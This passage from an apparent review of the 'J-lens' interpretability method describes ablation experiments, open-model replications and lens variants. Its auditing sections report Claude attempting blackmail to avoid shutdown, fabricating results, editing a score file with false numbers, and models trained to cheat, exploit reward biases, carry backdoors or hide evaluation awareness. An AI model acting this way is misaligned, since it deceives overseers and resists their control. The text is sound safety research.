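The J-lens direction for a word can also have different uses at different depths. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe an experiment that Anthropic's researchers ran in response to their suggestion. Claude read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country or a different one. Ablating the "France" direction late in the workspace made Claude less likely to say France under both instructions. Ablating it early hardly affected Claude's ability to name France when asked for the country, but Claude said France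 about five times as often when asked for a different one. The early direction seems to help Claude hold back an answer, even though J-lens directions are defined as promoting their words.

### Removing the ten most active directions

For a broader test, the researchers ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position, regardless of which words they corresponded to. They spared the vectors for the ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't just prevent Claude from giving its answer. Light, medium and heavy ablation differed in the range of layers they covered. Heavy ablation reduced accuracy to near zero on two-hop questions, which Claude normally answers almost perfectly. It affected next-token prediction much less at most positions in ordinary text.

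They then ran 14 tasks on Sonnet 4.5 and used the unablated Haiku 4.5 for comparison:

| Result of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Scores at or near normal, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, copying answers from a passage (SQuAD), judging sentiment, judging grammar (CoLA) |
| Scores well below Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, trivia without answer options (TriviaQA), analogies, summaries, translation, decoding a Caesar cipher, writing sonnets |
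| Much smaller loss with written working than without | Primary-school maths problems (GSM8K), counted as two tasks |

The researchers interpret this as evidence that the intervention spares routine processing but disrupts flexible reasoning. Another division fits most of the table about as well. In the tasks Claude could still do, it could choose an option, give a label or copy from the text. Most of the tasks it failed required words that weren't in the text. For example, MMLU and TriviaQA both test knowledge, but only TriviaQA requires Claude to produce the answer unaided. The exemption for likely next tokens protects the word Claude is about to output, but perhaps not the words it has planned for later in a translation or a sonnet.

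The results on the maths problems favour the researchers' interpretation, because the ablation did less harm when Claude wrote out its working, even though this also required it to produce many words. Writing down intermediate results may mean that Claude doesn't have to keep them in the J-space. The damage to text prediction also supports this interpretation. After the ablation, Claude remained fluent but produced generic continuations where its original prediction had depended on details such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of a botanist.

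Ablating the ten most active directions between layers 38 and 54 also made Claude's accounts of its own stream of consciousness detached and mechanical, whereas control perturbations of the same size had little effect. The same happened when Claude described another person's feelings, such as those of someone opening a letter from a friend after years of silence. The result therefore concerns how Claude describes experience in general, and it can't show whether Claude's descriptions of itself are accurate.

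### How J-lens vectors reach other parts of the model

The researchers also looked for attention heads that carry J-space content from place to place. They scored every head in the workspace on how strongly and how faithfully its weights copy J-lens vectors, then switched off the top 1 per cent. This reduced the share of planted thoughts that Claude reported from 54 to 9 per cent, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers didn't reduce it. In ordinary text, switching off the top-scoring heads changed Claude's top next-token prediction at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads. The top-scoring heads therefore seem to matter far more for passing on these concepts than for everyday prediction.

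Another experiment tested ambiguous inputs by replacing the embedding of a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", and gradually varying the proportions. It used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. The measurement didn't use the J-lens, so the change at this depth isn't just a product of that method. This pattern resembles the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found in other models.

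### Evidence from auditing

Anthropic also used the lens to examine behaviour that might be dangerous. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's email and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Before Claude wrote anything, the readout included "leverage" and "blackmail" as well as "fake" and "fictional". The researchers chose words from these prompts' readouts that indicated an artificial scenario and ablated their directions throughout the workspace. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the ablation.

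Without the intervention, Claude stated in its reasoning in 71 per cent of runs that the scenario was a test, and it never attempted blackmail. With the intervention, it stated this in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7 per cent). In most of the other runs it still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. The researchers conclude that recognising the test was only one of the reasons for Claude's good behaviour.

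Nanda has doubts about this result because it depends on text that Claude generated along the way. Ablating the direction for "test" might only stop Claude from writing the word. The rest of its reasoning may then develop differently, even if its underlying assessment of the scenario hasn't changed. The same problem affects any intervention whose result depends on a long sampled reply. It matters less for the two-hop questions, where the researchers measured the probabilities for a single next token.

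He still expects some real effect, because Claude also never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 normal runs where it didn't mention a test. If leaving out the word were enough to produce blackmail at the rate seen under ablation, we would expect about four attempts in those runs. This is modest evidence, since the runs came from only six prompts and those where Claude didn't mention a test may differ in other ways.

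#### Clues to unexplained behaviour

In an audit of Opus 4.5, an automated auditor returned fabricated search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. Claude ignored them and instead reported progress in interpretability that it had made up. The readout at the search results contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that Claude had taken them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it was reading. This case impressed Nanda because he wouldn't have thought of that explanation himself. In a test of Opus 4.6, Claude had to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the readout as Claude typed the false numbers.

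These cases are readouts without an intervention, so they suggest explanations but don't test them. Readouts can also fail to predict what Claude does next. When the researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin its reply by choosing an option it had earlier rejected, such as lower food costs over animal welfare, "BUT" appeared prominently in the readout. Claude still went on to argue for the option 88 per cent of the time.

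#### Models trained to misbehave

Two further tests used models whose hidden tendencies the researchers already knew. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the readout at the start of its replies included words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", while a normally trained model showed almost none. These words already appeared after the model was trained on synthetic documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. The readout can therefore show that training has made a concept prominent, but not whether the model will act on it. Nanda thinks this kind of misalignment is fairly easy to detect in any case.

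The other model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, such as by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model without this training, and the logit lens didn't find them in the trained one. Nanda considers this strong support for using the lens to generate hypotheses, though he warns that training a model on a narrow theme may make it represent that theme everywhere. The researchers also knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out from a list of mostly words like "assistant" and "chat".

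#### Training through reflection

If Claude reasons with directions tied to words it might say, training it to say different things should also affect its silent reasoning. The researchers tested this on Haiku 4.5. They interrupted transcripts of the model at work, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that expressed ethical principles. The evaluations included no request to reflect.

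Graders scored Haiku's progress reports on 27 transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug, from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). The training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. On 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive, the training lowered a similar score from 0.38 to 0.05, and ablating 63 words raised it to 0.23. This second ablation also made the original model more deceptive, raising its score from 0.38 to 0.48, so it didn't only undo the training.

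The first result is good evidence that the new behaviour depends on those directions, but weaker evidence for the researchers' broader account. Nanda notes that various theories of how language models work could have inspired the same training method. Both evaluations also depend on sampled text.

### Would the method find words anywhere?

Because the method defines directions by their effects on words, it seems bound to find content that looks like words. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, raise a version of this concern in the external commentary. J-lens vectors may influence many parts of the model because the lens selects directions with large effects. Each vector could act through a separate mechanism rather than a common system.

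The reporting results are weak evidence on this, since we would expect them from the definition of the J-lens. The two-hop controls are stronger evidence because the researchers found the concept's direction without the lens, Claude never said the word, and the part outside the J-space had much less effect. The line-length test also shows that Claude can use information that the lens doesn't display, so the method doesn't turn everything in the model into words.

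These results don't show that the J-lens vectors are the exact directions Claude uses. In the early workspace layers, the next MLP amplified some sparse autoencoder directions even more strongly than J-lens vectors. The researchers think this suggests that the lens only approximates the directions that matter, partly because it is limited to single tokens. Nanda agrees, and expects the errors to cause more problems when intervening on the model than when reading from it. An ablation may remove only part of a concept, and strengthening an intervention to compensate also amplifies the vector's errors.

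Butlin and his co-authors accept that some representations in Claude are available for both report and reasoning, but aren't convinced that these form a single integrated system. They consider the attention heads that copy J-lens vectors suggestive but inconclusive evidence of such a system, because a high average score could come from heads that each carry only some of the concepts. Nanda is persuaded that Claude stores intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it, but he is less confident about its detailed structure. He expects the lens to produce false positives and miss concepts in audits, and would use it more to suggest explanations than to confirm them.

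### Comparison with theories of conscious access

According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the J-space with such a workspace, but takes no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark but have several reservations. They think the experiments haven't fully demonstrated ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace, although the blended countries show something similar. The estimate of about 25 active J-lens vectors exceeds the three or four items that people are usually thought to hold in working memory, but many of the vectors may belong to the same idea. Claude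 also has no dedicated workspace neurons, little of the recurrent activity that sustains a thought in the brain, no body, and no lasting memory of events.

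## Replications and revised methods on open models

Outside researchers have fitted averaged Jacobians to open models because Claude's weights are private. Their results are mixed, and some researchers have changed the method to improve it.

### A partial reproduction on Qwen

In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda describes a reproduction he did with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, a 64-layer model. They fitted the J-lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens, leaving out the first four tokens of each, where activations are unusually large. They had to write new test prompts because the tests need questions Qwen can answer.

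| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping an item that the model is about to report | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to think about a concept | Moderate success |
| Comparing the geometry of J-lens vectors between layers | Bands of similar layers, less distinct than in Claude |
| Translation and spelling mistakes | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, which Nanda still counts as a success |
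| Multi-step facts | Swaps had some effect, but swapping the answer directly worked better |
| Rhyme and arithmetic | Failed |

The metric for readouts was the harmonic mean of the expected word's rank, which gives most weight to the prompts where the word ranks highest. If the word ranks 1st on one prompt and 1,000th on another, the harmonic mean is about 2. The metric for swaps was the change in the probability of the new correct answer. Nanda counts associations as a success because the readouts often contained relevant words other than the one word the test accepted for each prompt.

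The result on multi-step facts differs most from the result on Claude, where swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may differ by little more than a general direction for capital cities. He considered that explanation unlikely for Claude, but these results don't rule it out for Qwen. The failures on rhyme and arithmetic could come from mistakes in the reproduction or from the model being weaker.

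The team also quickly tried the method on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, using only four prompts. Fitting the lens took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs, and the readouts seemed reasonable, though the team didn't check them closely.

One finding on the 27B model had no counterpart in Anthropic's work. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and these appeared in the readout on ambiguous sentences, including crossword clues and lines of poetry. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the pun. When the researchers steered against the phrases' J-lens vectors, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. Across three kinds of wordplay, this steering made Qwen less likely to recognise the context. However, the researchers tested only two hand-picked prompts of each kind, and ablating the same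 directions had little effect.

### Why the J-lens lost on GPT-2

An attempted replication on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and medium (355 million) had a clearly negative result. A self-described beginner ran this informal replication using AI-written code, but included several useful checks. The derivatives closely matched finite differences, so faulty derivatives are unlikely to explain the result.

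The main test used 60 new prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The logit lens did better than a J-lens fitted on 30 sequences at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small. The token's median rank stayed between 1 and 43 with the logit lens but was in the thousands in early layers with the J-lens. Fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences hardly changed this. In GPT-2 medium, the logit lens did better at 22 of 23 layers, and the remaining layer was practically a tie.

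A second test measured the log-probability that each lens gave to tokens up to five positions ahead. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens's log-probabilities were 8 to 9 nats lower at every distance, so its probabilities were typically thousands of times lower. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew with distance from 5.0 to 7.3 nats. It was smaller than in GPT-2 small at every distance, although the write-up describes the gap as widening with model size.

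The choice of measure explains much of the first result. On Claude, too, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token through most of the model. Its advantage on Claude was in finding intermediate concepts, which the GPT-2 tests didn't cover. The second result is harder to dismiss, because the J-lens counts effects on later tokens and so should do well on a test of them. But log-probabilities heavily penalise a lens whose scores are badly scaled, even if it ranks the words sensibly.

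Measures based on rank can also give a high score to a lens that lists common tokens. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in each J-lens matrix, the J-lens scored best at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top-ranked token was always one of the same nine, which included commas and spaces. The remaining entries belonged to two of the coordinates in which GPT-2 has extreme activations.

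Before the unembedding, GPT-2 adds a constant that favours common tokens. Removing this constant worsened the J-lens's median rank at the first layer from 2,759 to 40,992. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a random ordering would give a median rank of about 25,000. Without the constant, the J-lens did worse than chance, which a lack of information alone can't explain.

Using too few prompts probably doesn't explain the J-lens's poor results on GPT-2, since using five times as many made almost no difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence mattered much more, improving the typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408. On Claude, leaving out the first few tokens made no meaningful difference. A few positions with extreme activations seem to distort GPT-2's average, but the J-lens still did worse in the comparison after they were removed.

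Model size could also matter, but a comparison of two versions of GPT-2 can't separate its effect from GPT-2's other peculiarities. Earlier work on the tuned lens found that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. A better test of the J-lens would use prompts with an unspoken intermediate concept, if GPT-2 can answer enough of them.

The length of the fitting texts may also affect the average. Elie's *J-space, open models* reports experiments that an AI agent ran and wrote up almost entirely on its own, so the results are tentative. The agent measured how far a push in one layer affects later tokens, in six models with 250 prompts each. The effect on the next token was at most a quarter of the immediate effect. In one Qwen model, the effect of a push in a middle layer seemed to last, and was still 56 per cent as large at a distance of 96 tokens as at 12.

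That measurement used 128-token texts, where only about the first 32 positions have a target 96 tokens later. With 4,096-token texts, the figure fell to 26 per cent. If this is right, lenses fitted on short texts overstate how long effects last, because their long-distance measurements all start from early positions.

### The R-lens

The R-lens appeared in August 2026 as an attempt to get readable words from early layers. Like the J-lens, it is an averaged Jacobian, but its backward pass through the normalisation steps and MLPs follows the relevance propagation rules described earlier. Unlike relevance patching, it leaves attention unchanged. The forward pass also stays the same, and the extra computation is negligible.

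*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* contains pairs of J-lenses and R-lenses for eight models with 4 billion to about 280 billion parameters. The developers fitted each pair on 25 prompts, using the same layers and token positions, so the two lenses differ only in the backward pass.

For mixture-of-experts models, the developers apply the MLP rules to all the experts and treat the router's weights as constants. Some of these models have a shared expert that runs on every token, and the developers multiply the gradient through it by a constant. They tried several values and settled on 4 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The released lens for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B uses only the basic rules.

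#### Where it helps

The developers tested the R-lens on multi-step facts, translation, associations, spelling mistakes and rhyme. At each layer, they measured how often the expected concept was among the top ten tokens. On average across layers, the R-lens beat the J-lens on six of the eight models. It had no advantage on the smallest ordinary model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model (Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in the released set).

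The advantage grew with model size and was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. This trend is less certain than it looks because the DeepSeek lens is the best of several variants, and the J-lens had no equivalent tuning. If the developers chose the variant using the same prompts used in the comparison, some of its advantage could come from that choice.

In the examples, the R-lens found concepts at much earlier layers than the J-lens. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 on the word "sushi", and the J-lens showed it at layer 14. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. But most concepts that the R-lens found early also appeared in the J-lens later, so the R-lens is more useful for tracing when a concept appears than for detecting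 whether it appears at all.

To test whether the models use these directions, the developers ablated each lens's vector for the intermediate concept at the second-to-last token of the prompt on 30 multi-step questions. They sampled eight answers to each question before and after the ablation, and another language model graded them. Ablating the R-lens vector reduced accuracy much more than ablating the J-lens or logit lens vector, except on the two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the ablation covered only the first half of the layers.

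This is better evidence than readable lists, although 30 questions is a small test. A larger loss could also mean that a vector overlaps with other concepts the model needs.

#### Why a modified derivative might work better

By construction, a J-lens vector is the direction that raises its word's score fastest on average, to first order. An R-lens vector doesn't have this property, so the R-lens must be justified by how well it works.

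The R-lens may work better because it is less noisy. A Jacobian across many layers is a product, so variation between texts compounds. Suppose each of 60 layers multiplies an effect by 1 plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. The effect still averages 1, but its standard deviation across texts is 3.1. Halving the error at each layer reduces this to 0.9, and reduces the standard error of an average over 25 independent samples from about 0.6 to about 0.2. In this toy model, the benefit is greatest for early layers and deep models, which is roughly where the R-lens helped most.

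Sampling noise probably isn't the whole explanation, because the early layers of Claude were still mostly unreadable with 1,000 prompts. The rules also change what the matrix measures. The J-lens multiplies a derivative by a whole activation. The earlier examples of normalisation and SiLU showed that a frozen slope can reproduce a component's whole output where the true derivative does not. The modified matrix may therefore be better for reading what an activation already contains, even though it is worse at predicting small changes. Fitting both lenses on many more prompts would help separate the two explanations, since more prompts should reduce only the noise.

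Either way, the results weaken one interpretation of Anthropic's findings, that early layers are unreadable because they contain little the model could put into words. As a check, the developers trained classifiers to tell ten related concepts apart, such as ten athletes. The R-lens came much closer than the J-lens to the earliest layer at which these classifiers were nearly perfect. But some early readouts only reflect the word being read. After "fourth", for example, the R-lens showed "fifth".

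### The J++ lens

Averaging the Jacobian over all positions gives positions with very noisy gradients the same weight as the others. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) introduce the J++ lens, which groups similar activations and averages the Jacobian within each group. It then combines these averages into a single matrix using learned weights, so using the lens takes no more computation than using a J-lens. The method also uses relevance propagation in the backward pass and filters out spurious tokens.

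Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, give the details. At each layer, a standard clustering algorithm sorts activations into eight groups, and the lens is

J⁺⁺ = Σᵢ wᵢ Jᵢ,

where Jᵢ is the averaged Jacobian of group i and wᵢ is its weight, which can be negative.

Suppose a direction maps to the right word with a strength of 1 at 90 per cent of positions, and to an unrelated word with a strength of 30 at the other 10 per cent. The plain average gives 0.9 for the right word and 3 for the unrelated one. If the two kinds of position fall into different groups, giving the second group a weight of zero removes the error. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the weights mostly discard groups with poor readouts.

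The weights are fitted on labelled tasks, whereas a J-lens needs no such labels. In one task, the model must give the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood, and the fitting favours weights that bring out "heart". A model with 32 layers has only 256 weights, which is too few to store much information, but they could still favour the kinds of concept in the tasks. Better results on similar tasks are therefore weaker evidence for the method than better results on different ones.

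Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens in all their evaluations. They ask readers to treat the update like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

#### An independent test on backdoors

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the J++ lens on an unrelated problem, looking for backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. They subtracted the original model's weights from those of the backdoored version, took the leading singular vectors of the difference, and used different lenses to translate them into words. If the backdoor made the model talk about whales, a good lens would rank "whale" near the top.

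The experiments covered 12 combinations of backdoor and training method. The J++ lens ranked the target word higher than the logit lens did in all 12, and higher than the J-lens did in 11. It put a target word in the top ten in 11. The J-lens improved on the logit lens's median rank across layers in 10 combinations, but it seldom improved the ranking that combined all layers, because it promoted the same unrelated words in many layers.

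The weights came from tasks unrelated to backdoors, so this is good evidence that they can improve the matrix more generally. The published J++ lens used 64 prompts, compared with 300 for the J-lens, so the improvement didn't come from more data. The R-lens had shown no advantage on a model of this size, which suggests that the clustering matters, though the tasks were different.

When the researchers applied the lenses to differences in activations instead of weights, both lenses helped with backdoors that produced a fixed reply or a particular topic, but not with one that made the model comply with harmful requests. The score also requires the target word, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

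### Tests as a detector

Auditors want to know whether a model recognises a test without saying so, as Claude did in the blackmail scenario. To test a detector for this, they need to know, for each prompt, whether the model thought it was being tested. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to indicate this in its answers. They first fine-tuned it on about 164,000 synthetic documents about AI models that add the symbol § to their answers when they think they are being evaluated. Further training then stopped it from discussing evaluation or the symbol in its reasoning.

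The symbol seems to track evaluation reasonably well. Telling the model that it was being evaluated made the symbol more frequent on most datasets, and telling it the opposite reduced the frequency to below 1 per cent. But the symbol was mainly associated with prompts that the original model had recognised in its reasoning as test questions. It was slightly less common on prompts where the original model had said that the request seemed intended as an evaluation.

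Donnelly and colleagues fitted a J-lens on the original model and applied it to the trained one before the symbol appeared. They compared the lens's probabilities for words about evaluation with those for words about deployment. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen response with the symbol scores higher than one without it (0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect). The table shows the best version of each method just before the model starts to reason. The probe is a simple classifier on activations, and the activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

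| Dataset | J-lens | Linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The J-lens has the highest median, but this overstates its usefulness. In BBH, the first word of the prompt predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, so scores there are weak evidence of evaluation awareness. Without BBH, the J-lens's median falls to 0.657. The J-lens scores also come from the best of 22 ways of scoring the readout. A version using Anthropic's word list had a median of only 0.531, and an auditor without labels wouldn't know which version to choose. The researchers conclude that none of the methods is reliable, even though this model relies on fairly obvious cues.

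An informal test, which its author posted as a comment under Nanda's review, supports a similar conclusion. It used a published J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, compared with 0.690 for a baseline that only weighted the words in the transcript. The improvement was smaller than the margin the author had set in advance. On control inputs with no hidden hint, the lens scored 0.591, which the author describes as chance. But the reported interval runs from 0.532 to 0.659, so if the score is an AUC, for which chance is 0.5, the lens may have responded slightly to something other than a hidden hint.

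*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counts words about falsehood in J-lens readouts and treats a low count as a sign that the model accepts a false statement. The readouts gave no evidence that the model thought the statements were false. But the absence of such words is weak evidence of belief unless the same readouts reliably contain them when a model does disbelieve something.

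Training a classifier on J-lens features can work better than reading word lists. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained such a classifier to detect when a model's written reasoning doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. They compared activations from faithful and unfaithful reasoning on the same question, found the J-lens vectors that best matched the difference, and tracked those vectors across layers and stages of the reasoning.

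Averaged over five datasets, the classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 0.749 on Qwen3 and 0.737 on Llama 3.1, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best single baseline on each model. But on two of the Qwen3 datasets, a probe on the last token came within 4 percentage points of the classifier. The main comparison also has no baseline that tracks other directions over the same layers and stages, so the gain could come from tracking the whole process instead of from the Jacobian.

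Word lists can also hide differences between directions. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found the direction that separates Qwen3-32B's usual assistant behaviour from role-play in each of 31 languages. The cosine with the English direction ranged from 0.378 in Swahili to 0.911 in Spanish. But when they approximated each direction with J-lens vectors, the first vector chosen was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the languages. The differences affected behaviour, as steering away from a language's own assistant direction produced slightly more harmful answers than steering away from the English one.

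### Selecting directions before training an autoencoder

The singular values of an averaged Jacobian can be useful without word lists. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues found that removing the 768 least sensitive directions from Gemma-2-2B's activations often improved simple classifiers. They then tested whether this also helps sparse autoencoders learn better features.

The researchers designed a new autoencoder for the test. It applies a learned linear map to the activation, compares the result with 16,384 learned directions, and keeps the best matches, usually 40 or 80. It then sums those same directions, weighted by how well they matched, and uses a second learned map to convert the sum back into an activation. They trained one version on full activations and another on activations without the insensitive directions.

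On the 36-task benchmark, both versions did better than the existing autoencoders at both layers tested. The two versions performed about equally well in most settings, so the improvement came mainly from the new design. Removing the insensitive directions gave a consistent advantage only at layer 12 with 80 matches. On the broader set of 113 tasks, both versions were only marginally better than existing autoencoders and again performed similarly.

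Removing those directions made the autoencoder use more of its learned directions (81 to 99 per cent, compared with 62 to 89 per cent), but it also made the reconstructed activations less useful to the model. Deleting the activation raises the model's prediction error. The autoencoder trained on full activations avoided 97 to 99 per cent of that rise, while the one trained with the directions removed avoided 89 to 94 per cent. Putting the removed part back raised the second figure to 99 per cent, so the autoencoder itself caused little of the loss.

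The experiment on simple classifiers also needs another control. The researchers compared the reduced activations only with the full ones, so removing 768 directions chosen another way might improve the classifiers just as much. One could test this by removing the 768 directions along which activations vary least, which can be found without a Jacobian.
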